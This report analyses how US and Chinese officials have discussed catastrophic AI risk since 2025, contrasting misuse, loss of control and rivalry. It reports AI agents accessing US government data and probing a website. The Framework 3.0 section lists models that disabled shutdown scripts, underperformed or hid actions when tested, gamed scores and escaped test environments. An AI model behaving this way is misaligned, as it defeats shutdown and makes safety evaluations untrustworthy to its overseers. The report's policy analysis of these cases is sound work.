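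The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China and about 60 other signatories endorsed. This contrast, which advocates of the symmetry argument sometimes cite, is weak evidence of how much either government worries about catastrophic risk. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation, so a government that feared engineered pathogens or rogue AI might as easily have signed it as refused. Britain, which had founded the series of summits, also refused to sign, and complained that the text did not do enough on the harder questions of national security.

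Vance was less dismissive in an interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that May. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance accepted the premise but said he did not know, because China might carry on while America stopped. This was one of the few times in 2025 that a senior member of the administration answered a direct question about loss of control.

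In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety." He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the Commerce Department also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus kept the misuse risks that testers already knew how to measure and left little room for dangers that researchers expected mainly from future systems.

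### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. CIO Dive counted more than 90 federal policy actions in it and reported that Trump promised at the launch that America would win the AI race. The plan's introduction opens by stating that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In his own preface, Trump sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. Trump applied this goal to trade in an export order he signed the day the plan was published. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), selling American AI abroad would reduce the world's reliance on "adversarial nations".

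Three passages of the plan deal with dangers from AI itself. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, signed the document, so the passages have authority. Their main proposals were these:

| Subject | What the advisers feared | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | CAISI should test models for these abilities in partnership with their developers |
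| Biosecurity | New ways for malicious people to make dangerous pathogens | Federally funded laboratories should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Nobody fully understands why a model produces a given output, so its behaviour is hard to predict | The Pentagon's research agency should lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |

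The passage on frontier models keeps two of Biden's three examples, weapons and cyberattacks, in slightly broader terms. The advisers also gave a new reason for testing. American models are the most advanced, they wrote, so their risks are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. The same tests therefore address two concerns: what American models could do in the wrong hands, and what Chinese models could do later.

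The advisers went further than Biden on biosecurity in one respect, which was that they wanted to enforce DNA synthesis screening rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. Screening at this stage is sensible because someone who gets a dangerous design from an AI model still has to obtain the physical material. The advisers accepted that AI could contribute to a man-made outbreak, which acknowledges catastrophic misuse as plainly as anything in Biden's order.

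The passage on control is harder to interpret. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, and researchers use "AI control" to mean methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Both matter a great deal to people who fear losing control of AI, but the advisers' stated reason for funding them was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. They did not discuss models that deceive their developers, copy themselves or resist correction. The plan does not include tests for autonomous malicious acts like those in Biden's memorandum.

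The advisers also asked the federal standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but did not ask it to remove weapons or cyberattacks. This is decent evidence that hostility to the word "safety" was mainly hostility to the topics conservatives thought Biden's officials had included under it. But there was also hostility to the idea of runaway AI. Sacks wrote on social media in August 2025 that "doomer" narratives based on a rapid take-off to superhuman AI had been wrong.

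### Trump on biological weapons

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump said that reckless experiments abroad had caused the pandemic and that many countries were still doing extremely risky research on man-made pathogens. He announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans such weapons, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". This was a substantial proposal because the convention has never had a formal verification system.

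In the speech, Trump presented pathogens as the threat and AI as the remedy, so people who quote it as a warning about AI usually misread it. He also said that AI could be dangerous as well as a great good, but he did not connect that danger with weapons. The speech is fair evidence that he took engineered pandemics seriously. It is unclear whether he thought AI made them more likely, although his own advisers had written two months earlier that it did.

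### New cyber abilities and the orders of June 2026

By mid-2026, leading models had become so good at finding software flaws that the White House changed how it talked about the models. The clearest example is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, with companies taking part voluntarily. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Trump had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it would weaken America's advantage.

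In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump boasted of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years and refused to stifle innovation with heavy regulation. The accompanying summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued global leadership. Trump had presented federal attention to model risks as an obstacle to innovation in January 2025, but seventeen months later he was presenting some of it as part of national defence.

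Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of US and Chinese agencies, describes the order as a framework for evaluating "national security capabilities rather than general AI safety concerns". The order focuses on AI's ability to find vulnerabilities, write software to exploit them and attack critical infrastructure. The analysis warns that a process designed for cyber defence may miss dangers such as biological misuse and autonomous behaviour. The order therefore treated cyberattacks more seriously than the Action Plan did, but gave less attention to the other kinds of misuse that are feared.

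The Commerce Department's language moved in the same direction. According to Asia Society, the department used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because adversaries and non-state groups might get around the model's safeguards. The concern was misuse, most likely by foreign actors.

"Control" appears in another presidential document from June 2026, a memorandum to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises its instructions as adopting AI faster while making sure that systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable". Here "controllable" refers to whether a system obeys its operators. That is closer to the subject of loss of control than the Chinese leadership's old formula about "controllable" technology, which usually referred to national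 self-reliance. But any military wants equipment that obeys its operators, so the requirement does not imply a belief that AI could one day escape all human control.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI caused alarm by warning that AI was rapidly becoming more capable in ways they did not fully understand. Trump responded at the UN on 22 September. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he compared their warnings with the "hoax" of climate change and said the same people were now claiming "that AI is going to kill us all". He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He also said that AI was amazing "but we have to be careful", though he did not specify what to be careful of.

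Kratsios took the same position at the Security Council the next day. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio had warned the members about AI that works independently of human control, a danger he said no country could contain alone. Kratsios rejected any "globalist" system for controlling the technology and saw no reason to pause its development, as Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported. He said that the United States was already taking steps to proceed safely and responsibly. He objected mainly to international control, which a government can oppose whether or not it is worried about the danger. Trump's comparison with a hoax, however, was a judgement on the danger itself.

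The White House had reason to say more after Nextgov, a trade publication on government technology, reported that month that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with the industry instead of regulating it. The companies would in effect police themselves, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

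On 4 October Trump put Clayton, an intelligence chief, in charge of a new task force on AI. Trump described its purpose as making sure that America "continues to lead the World" and improving Americans' lives, not as watching for catastrophic threats. The other members Fortune names are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The intelligence agencies have also expressed concern about falling behind. Their public threat assessment of March 2025 treated AI largely as a field in which China hoped to displace the United States by 2030.

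### Why Trump renamed AI "super intelligence"

At the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025, Trump said that he could not stand the name "artificial intelligence", because the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". According to Hendrix, he tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, and on 19 September 2026 he asked his social media followers to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". Three days later, he settled on "super" at the UN, telling delegates that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

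Trump also had political reasons for the new label. Walker places the campaign amid protests over data centres, fears about jobs and advisers' warnings that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to improve AI's image. Hendrix connects it with Trump's wish to project dominance. These explanations are reasonably compatible, since a grander name for AI also makes the companies building it and the country that leads in it sound more impressive.

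Trump's order of 29 September gives "superintelligence" an existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives, which would include a program that recommends films. Researchers have long used the word more narrowly, for an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and much of the literature on loss of control is about such a system. An American official's reference to "the risks of super intelligence" therefore does not show that Washington has adopted the researchers' concern. Trump's stated reason for changing the term is that the new words better capture the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities", and it does not mention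 danger.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A narrower definition could in principle bring the official term closer to how researchers use it. But officials have used the term broadly. They apply it to lessons for schoolchildren, permits for data centres and a programme of AI for science on the government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. When a reporter asked in November whether an AI-related fault might have grounded the country's flights, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, began by correcting "AI" to "SI".

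The renaming makes official concern harder to measure, because counts of the word "superintelligence" in federal documents will rise whatever officials believe. Anyone in government who wants to warn about machines that surpass people has also lost the usual word for them. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve "super intelligence" for models at or near that level. If it does, the two branches will use the same term for different things.

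### Bessent's speech

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, a week before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. In his prepared text, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

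Bessent's speech matters because of his rank. Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations that produced the AI talks, so he was describing the administration's policy. Speaking of risk at all also took some independence, since the president had called the loudest warnings a hoax seven weeks earlier. Testing before release is a practical measure, and keeping humans in command means preventing loss of control.

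Bessent's words are close to Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, and they have the same weaknesses. Bessent did not say how people might lose command or what would follow if they did. "Human judgment" could refer to an officer approving a strike, a bank checking an automated decision or a developer restraining a model that resists correction. He was also preparing for a summit, when any government has reason to sound responsible. An analyst who considers Xi's phrase weak evidence of a fear of rogue AI has to treat Bessent's the same way.

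Trump came a little closer to discussing catastrophic AI risk on 4 December. While praising his new name for AI, he said that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that", Giella reports. The remark is of some interest because he had mocked such fears in September, but it was an aside about a brand name.

### Three concerns in the record

The main texts on American policy look quite different when the three concerns about risk are separated. Much of the confusion about that policy comes from treating any mention of risk as the same concern.

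| Text or speech | Misuse | Loss of control | Losing to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and memorandum, 2023–24 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Named as a danger | Present |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | Absent | Absent | Implied by "dominance" |
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | By authoritarian states | Absent | Prominent |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and pathogens | Research on control, mainly to make AI usable | The main theme |
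| Trump at the UN, September 2025 | Pathogens, with AI as a remedy | Absent | Not in the AI remarks |
| Order and memorandum, June 2026 | Mainly cyberattacks | "Controllable" military systems | Present, as American leadership |
| Trump at the UN, September 2026 | A vague call for care | Ridiculed | Prominent |
| Bessent, November 2026 | General "shared risks" | Human judgment "in command" | Prominent |

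The Trump administration dropped concern about misuse from its first AI orders, but returned to it within months and then focused on cyberattacks. The Action Plan had a section on biological weapons, but officials said much less about them in 2026. President Biden had defined loss of control as a danger, whereas under Trump it appeared only as a research topic and in a few reassuring phrases. Officials already feared losing to China under Biden, and under Trump they judged everything else by how it affected that competition.

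The fear that China will release a better model often supports the opposite policy from concern about catastrophic risk. It gives officials a reason to hurry a release that they would have reason to delay if they were afraid the model would help terrorists make a pathogen. Testing American models is one of the few measures that officials with either fear would support, which may be why it survived.

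### Was the concern renamed or dropped?

Trump's officials arguably renamed and narrowed the government's concern about catastrophic AI risk, so that the break of January 2025 was more in rhetoric than in substance. They kept Biden's institute under another name and told it to test for weapons and cyber risks. The Action Plan called for enforceable DNA screening and research on AI control, and a year later Trump ordered new tests of frontier models despite his own misgivings. His officials had an obvious reason to change the vocabulary, since many of their supporters had come to associate "AI safety" with censorship and left-wing regulation. Calling it "security" let them pursue some of the same work without that association.

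One can argue that the Trump administration dropped the government's earlier concern about catastrophic AI risk. No order or plan of Trump's has restored Biden's warning about AI evading human oversight, even though AI agents have since attacked real government websites. Trump abolished the only reporting requirement that bound developers and has relied on voluntary arrangements. His advisers justified research on AI control by its usefulness to the military. When prominent researchers warned of extinction, Trump compared them to people spreading a hoax, which he would have had little reason to do if his government still held the old concern under a new name.

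The evidence supports the first account for misuse and, in the president's case, the second for loss of control. On misuse, Biden's order and Trump's plan name the same weapons and the same kinds of cyberattack, a match specific enough to rule out coincidence. On loss of control, the remaining phrases are too general to be strong evidence. Little can be inferred from the silence of other senior officials, and Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that at least one of them had thought about the problem. But Trump could easily repeat Biden's sentence about human oversight, and he has chosen to ridicule the idea instead.

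## What has China's government said about catastrophic AI risk since January 2025?

Since January 2025, Chinese leaders have moved from general calls for human control of AI to naming loss of control as a danger that governments must prevent. President Xi Jinping made that change himself in July 2026, in front of foreign guests. The most detailed warnings still come from technical experts working under the internet regulator, who have written about weapons knowledge, models that deceive their testers and AI that competes with people for control. The leadership's instructions to its own officials are vaguer, and several official texts rank the gravest risks low or omit them.

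### Xi Jinping

Xi discussed AI safety twice in early 2025 with the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials. At the Politburo's study sessions, an expert usually lectures and Xi then tells the members what he wants from them, so his remarks are close to orders. The session on 28 February was about "constructing a safer China". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Xi put AI risks under public security, along with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, and wanted officials to act before harm occurred. The Central Committee had grouped AI with similar issues in July 2024, so Xi was confirming an existing instruction.

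On 25 April, Xi told a Politburo session devoted to AI that the technology brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for laws, policies, rules on use and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies, all to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He had used the same three words at a Politburo session on AI in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence that recent progress had alarmed him. The request for early warning and emergency response is stronger evidence of concern, because a government needs such systems only if it thinks something could go badly wrong. But Xi did not say which emergency he had in mind, and a wave of deepfakes or a failed power grid would also call for an emergency response. He also spent much of the session on making China self-reliant in chips and software.

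On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending. Premier Li Qiang had gone in the previous two years, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference notes that nobody so senior had attended before 2024. In his speech (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), Xi asked a series of questions, starting with how to "get along with thinking machines". Later, in a passage that MIRI quotes, he said that because AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", countries had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The measures he listed were laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

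Xi had asked the Politburo for the same measures fifteen months earlier, but he now gave them a different aim. In 2025 they were meant to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and in 2026 they were meant to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control at all times. The change matters because "controllable" can refer to national self-reliance, while "loss of control" can't easily mean a lack of it. "Loss of control" could still mean that the Party loses control of information, but Xi tied the danger to how fast the technology was improving, which fits a worry about AI itself better than a worry about what people post online.

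The speech is weaker evidence of concern than its wording alone suggests. Xi was addressing foreign governments whose support he wanted. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) shows that he combined the call for human control with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. His first observation, ahead of the one on risk, was about innovation and open-source AI. He did not say how people might lose control of AI or what that would look like.

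### Ding Xuexiang and Li Qiang

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 that reckless competition among countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding heads the Party's commission for science and technology and is one of the seven members of its highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee. He spoke the day after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

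Concordia AI considers this a sign of heightened concern because top officials have rarely applied the label to a particular risk, and when they applied it to finance, concrete government action tended to follow or accompany it. The argument is reasonable, but the parallel with finance is imperfect. The financial warnings mainly concerned China's own banks and borrowers, whom the government could order to change. In Davos, Ding was speaking mostly to foreigners, and he applied the label to competition between countries, not to any particular thing that AI might do. He promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", which commits China to little, since each government decides for itself what is reckless.

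Ding also compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Trump's advisers made a similar argument six months later, when they justified research on AI control by the military's need for reliable systems. Someone could make either argument whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

Li Qiang raised AI safety with a foreign audience in 2025 but left it out when he set the government's work for the year. At the World AI Conference in July, he said that humans should always control AI and called for a global governance framework as soon as possible. In March, he had delivered the Government Work Report, the main annual statement of the government's priorities, to the national legislature. The report had new references to large models and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), but Concordia AI found nothing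 in it on AI safety. It is mostly about the economy, though, and one of its drafters did raise safety at a press conference.

### Plans for officials and plans for foreigners

On 25 February 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, released a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the one from 2005. It lists AI safety among the risks officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. The plan is better evidence of concern than most speeches because it is for domestic use and requires officials to prepare, though it doesn't specify which AI dangers they should prepare for. In September 2025, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents. These would have been a natural place to describe a model escaping human control or an AI-assisted epidemic, but Concordia AI's *AI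 Safety in China #23* notes that they did not explicitly address frontier risks.

In October 2025 the Central Committee published its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the direction of policy from 2026 to 2030. Few documents have more authority within China. The committee told officials to strengthen AI governance by improving laws, policies, rules on use and ethical guidelines, repeating the first half of Xi's April list almost word for word. In a separate passage it listed AI, along with biology, nuclear technology and space, among the newer fields in which China must build up its national security capabilities. But it named no danger in either passage, and it gave more prominence to AI Plus, the campaign to spread AI through the economy.

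The foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, during that year's conference in Shanghai, for an audience of foreign governments. One of its thirteen points is about safety, and in it the ministry asks for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Most of the others are about topics such as infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries. Trump's advisers emphasized dominance in the plan they published three days earlier, but they were more specific than the ministry about weapons and pathogens.

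Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. On the day of Xi's Shanghai speech in 2026, the foreign ministry was still promising to work for the organisation's early launch, according to a headline in CRI's *시진핑 주석, 인공지능이 인류의 통제 아래 있도록 해야* (2026), from the Korean service of China's state radio. The proposal is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because an organisation in Shanghai that helps set the world's AI rules would be useful to China even if its leaders weren't worried about the technology. The evidence would be stronger if China gave the organisation some power over Chinese developers, such as a right to inspect their tests.

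### Framework 2.0 on weapons and loss of control

Chinese concern about catastrophe is most explicit in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. Its contributors included research laboratories, universities, companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and the main technical organisations close to the government.

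Sheehan and Singer translate one of the risks as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people, not that an AI system escapes its operators. Anyone who searches Chinese documents for the phrase to find warnings about rogue AI will therefore also find some warnings about terrorists.

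In version 1.0, the committee said that AI could help non-experts make such weapons, and in version 2.0 it explained how. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, describes the reasoning. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also look up documents to draw on when they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists or terrorists could use the models' training knowledge and the retrieved documents to acquire know-how, and even to design, make and use the weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with military uses.

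TC260 proposed only limited safeguards. It advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training, as it had in version 1.0, but a model can still look up documents it never saw in training. The committee also warned that open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but it proposed only a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Xi was still encouraging open-source AI in July 2026.

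The committee wrote that sudden leaps in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded", and that a system might then acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with the risk of "vying with humanity for control". Most of this scenario was already in 1.0, but TC260 now gave it more importance. It made preventing loss of control one of the principles for the whole framework, whereas 1.0 had only listed the danger among ethical risks. The first point in a new appendix on trustworthy AI was that people need to keep the final decision at critical stages. The committee also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

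Two experts explained the new version to Chinese readers without playing this down. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy, such as weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves beyond control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the aim was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so the regulator was at least willing to let officials and companies read the framework that way.

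Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260's framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, and their evidence is good. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly was only a week away. Version 1.0 quickly led to a plan for Chinese technical standards, some of which are now in force. The framework also includes a grading scheme for Chinese regulators to adapt, which would be unnecessary if its purpose were only diplomatic. But TC260 also published an English translation and said that it wrote version 1.0 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which both suggest some diplomatic purpose.

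It is less clear how much the framework reveals about the regulator's intentions. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues instead that the CAC has grown cautious about new binding rules and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence without them. If that is right, the framework is partly a substitute for regulation. Both accounts could be true, but of different risks. Standards could arrive soon for labelling AI-generated content and much later, if at all, for models that resist their operators.

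### What changed in Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, as before at the opening of Cybersecurity Week and with an English text. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, lists among the drafters two bodies under or close to the CAC: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

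TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns more strongly about loss of control than version 2.0 did, mainly because it describes reported developments rather than possible ones. Its preface says that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction of this will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same, is central to many Western arguments about losing control.

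The committee then lists deviant behaviour among the safety risks of models themselves. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse instructions. A box gives cases taken from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could go on working.
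- Some noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises problems for controlling and interrupting AI systems and for the validity of safety tests. The first case weakens its earlier advice, since a one-click control is of little use against a model that disables it. The cases closely resemble ones that American researchers and companies had disclosed about American models. The drafters had also relied on American work in 1.0, but this time they drew their own conclusions from it, which is better evidence of concern.

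The committee devotes a section of 3.0 to cyberattacks. It expects AI to let unskilled people carry out attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and to make defences that rely on fixed rules structurally outdated. It also says that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions, might form its own intention to attack a network while pursuing a legitimate goal, and in severe cases cause widespread damage without warning. This would be both a cyberattack and a loss of control. Trump's June 2026 order also addressed AI's ability to attack networks, but mainly as something hostile people would exploit.

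State media described the framework in tamer terms. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) stressed grading risks, matching measures to grades, and covering the whole chain from data to suppliers. An official from the CAC's data centre spoke of contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components. Neither that report nor the official notice mentioned loss of control, even though preventing it is one of the framework's five principles. Both also omitted nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but since they left out a principle that the framework does contain, this omission doesn't show whether TC260 kept or dropped the subject. The case that 3.0 goes further than 2.0 rests on loss of control and cyberattacks.

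Other evidence on biological weapons from the same month is mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* led its 10 September briefing with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Five days later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the danger that people would use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of preventing loss of control and abuse and cited the framework released the day before, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026). He did not mention biological weapons, evidently because the government's approved language covered loss of control but not pathogens.

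Framework 3.0 also reflects the government's economic priorities. The paragraph that promises to study common norms for "catastrophic risks" also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Regulators are to tolerate mistakes in new technology within controlled trials, but to act promptly on risks to human survival. The framework again lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain safety risk. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng explained that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies.

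### How one phrase travelled

Much of Framework 3.0 repeats Xi's Shanghai speech from two months earlier. Its first sentence, about an unprecedented period of innovation and the "enormous power" of new technologies, comes almost directly from the speech. So does its principle on loss of control, including the list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The foreign ministry's answer on biological weapons also follows the speech. The speech, the framework and the ministry's answer are therefore evidence of one decision rather than three separate signs of growing alarm.

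TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi said anything similar in his Shanghai speech. The idea may have passed from experts to Xi, the same route Sheehan had traced for the demand for human control. Xi's speechwriters may also have found it elsewhere, since it was fairly well known by 2026. But if experts did persuade the leadership both times, their documents deserve more weight than their legal status suggests, because they give some indication of what Xi may say a year or two later.

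After Xi spoke, it also became safer for others to say more. The warning about human survival in *Qiushi* followed in November 2026. The journal's readers are mostly Party members, so the warning usefully complements a speech for foreigners.

### Texts that point the other way

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, two months after Framework 2.0. It ranked risks for Chinese policymakers and companies by three measures: how severe the harm would be, how likely it was, and how mature the technology behind it was. Concordia AI gives the results for two of them:

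| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in general AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

A leak of customer data therefore ranked above the loss of human control. This is partly because the method lowers a risk's rank both for being unlikely and for depending on immature technology. That arguably counts the same factor twice, because a disaster is already unlikely if the technology for it does not yet exist. The method also gives no extra weight to irreversible harm. CAICT did advise long-term monitoring and technical preparation, which it would not have done if it thought the idea of losing control was absurd.

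The report did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. On cyberattacks, CAICT tested fifteen open-source coding models from Chinese companies and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. It warned that such models might make large-scale autonomous attacks possible.

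This is the best evidence against the idea that Chinese officials as a whole fear rogue AI, because CAICT advises the ministry that promotes the AI industry and discussed priorities, which most official texts avoid. But the ranking depended on a judgement that loss of control was unlikely soon, and ten months later TC260 was describing models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts. Those incidents were far less serious than a general AI escaping human control, but they make CAICT's judgement look less secure than it did in 2025.

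Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, outranks the experts at CAICT and TC260. His September 2026 essay put propaganda and unrest first, which probably reflects his ministry's priorities. In a 2025 essay, discussed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, he wrote that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, and called for stronger risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI thought this slogan suggested concern about loss of control, but that reading seems too generous because the phrase is so old. Chen's essays show that the security service regards AI as dangerous, mainly because of what China's enemies and discontented citizens might do with it.

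The State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025. Such papers are published in both Chinese and English, mainly to explain China's positions to foreigners. This one described the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes it was the first central government policy document to highlight the problem. The white paper also called for human control of weapon systems. But its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues didn't mention AI, although those are the fields in which most experts fear a mass-casualty event. The white paper probably singled out chemicals because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI with the international body that polices the chemical weapons ban, and officials wanted to mention it. The focus on chemicals is therefore weak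 evidence of which weapons worried them most.

A similar gap between experts and leaders appeared that month at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. An expert group co-led by Yi Zeng released a report in which it referred to threats to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments and the deployment of models. The official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

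### Words for home and words for abroad

| Text | Authority | Main audience | Most specific danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Standing Committee member | Foreign | Reckless competition |
| Emergency plan, February 2025 | State Council | Domestic | None named |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Top leader | Domestic | Risks never met before |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Foreign ministry | Foreign | General safety risks |
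| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Experts under the CAC | Mainly domestic | Weapons knowledge; AI competing for control |
| Five-Year Plan recommendations, October 2025 | Central Committee | Domestic | None named |
| CAICT report, November 2025 | Ministry think tank | Domestic | Cyberattacks; loss of control ranked low |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | State Council | Mainly foreign | AI and chemicals |
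| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Top leader | Foreign | Loss of control |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Experts under the CAC | Mainly domestic | Models that deceive or resist; autonomous cyberattacks |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Minister of state security | Domestic | Propaganda and unrest |

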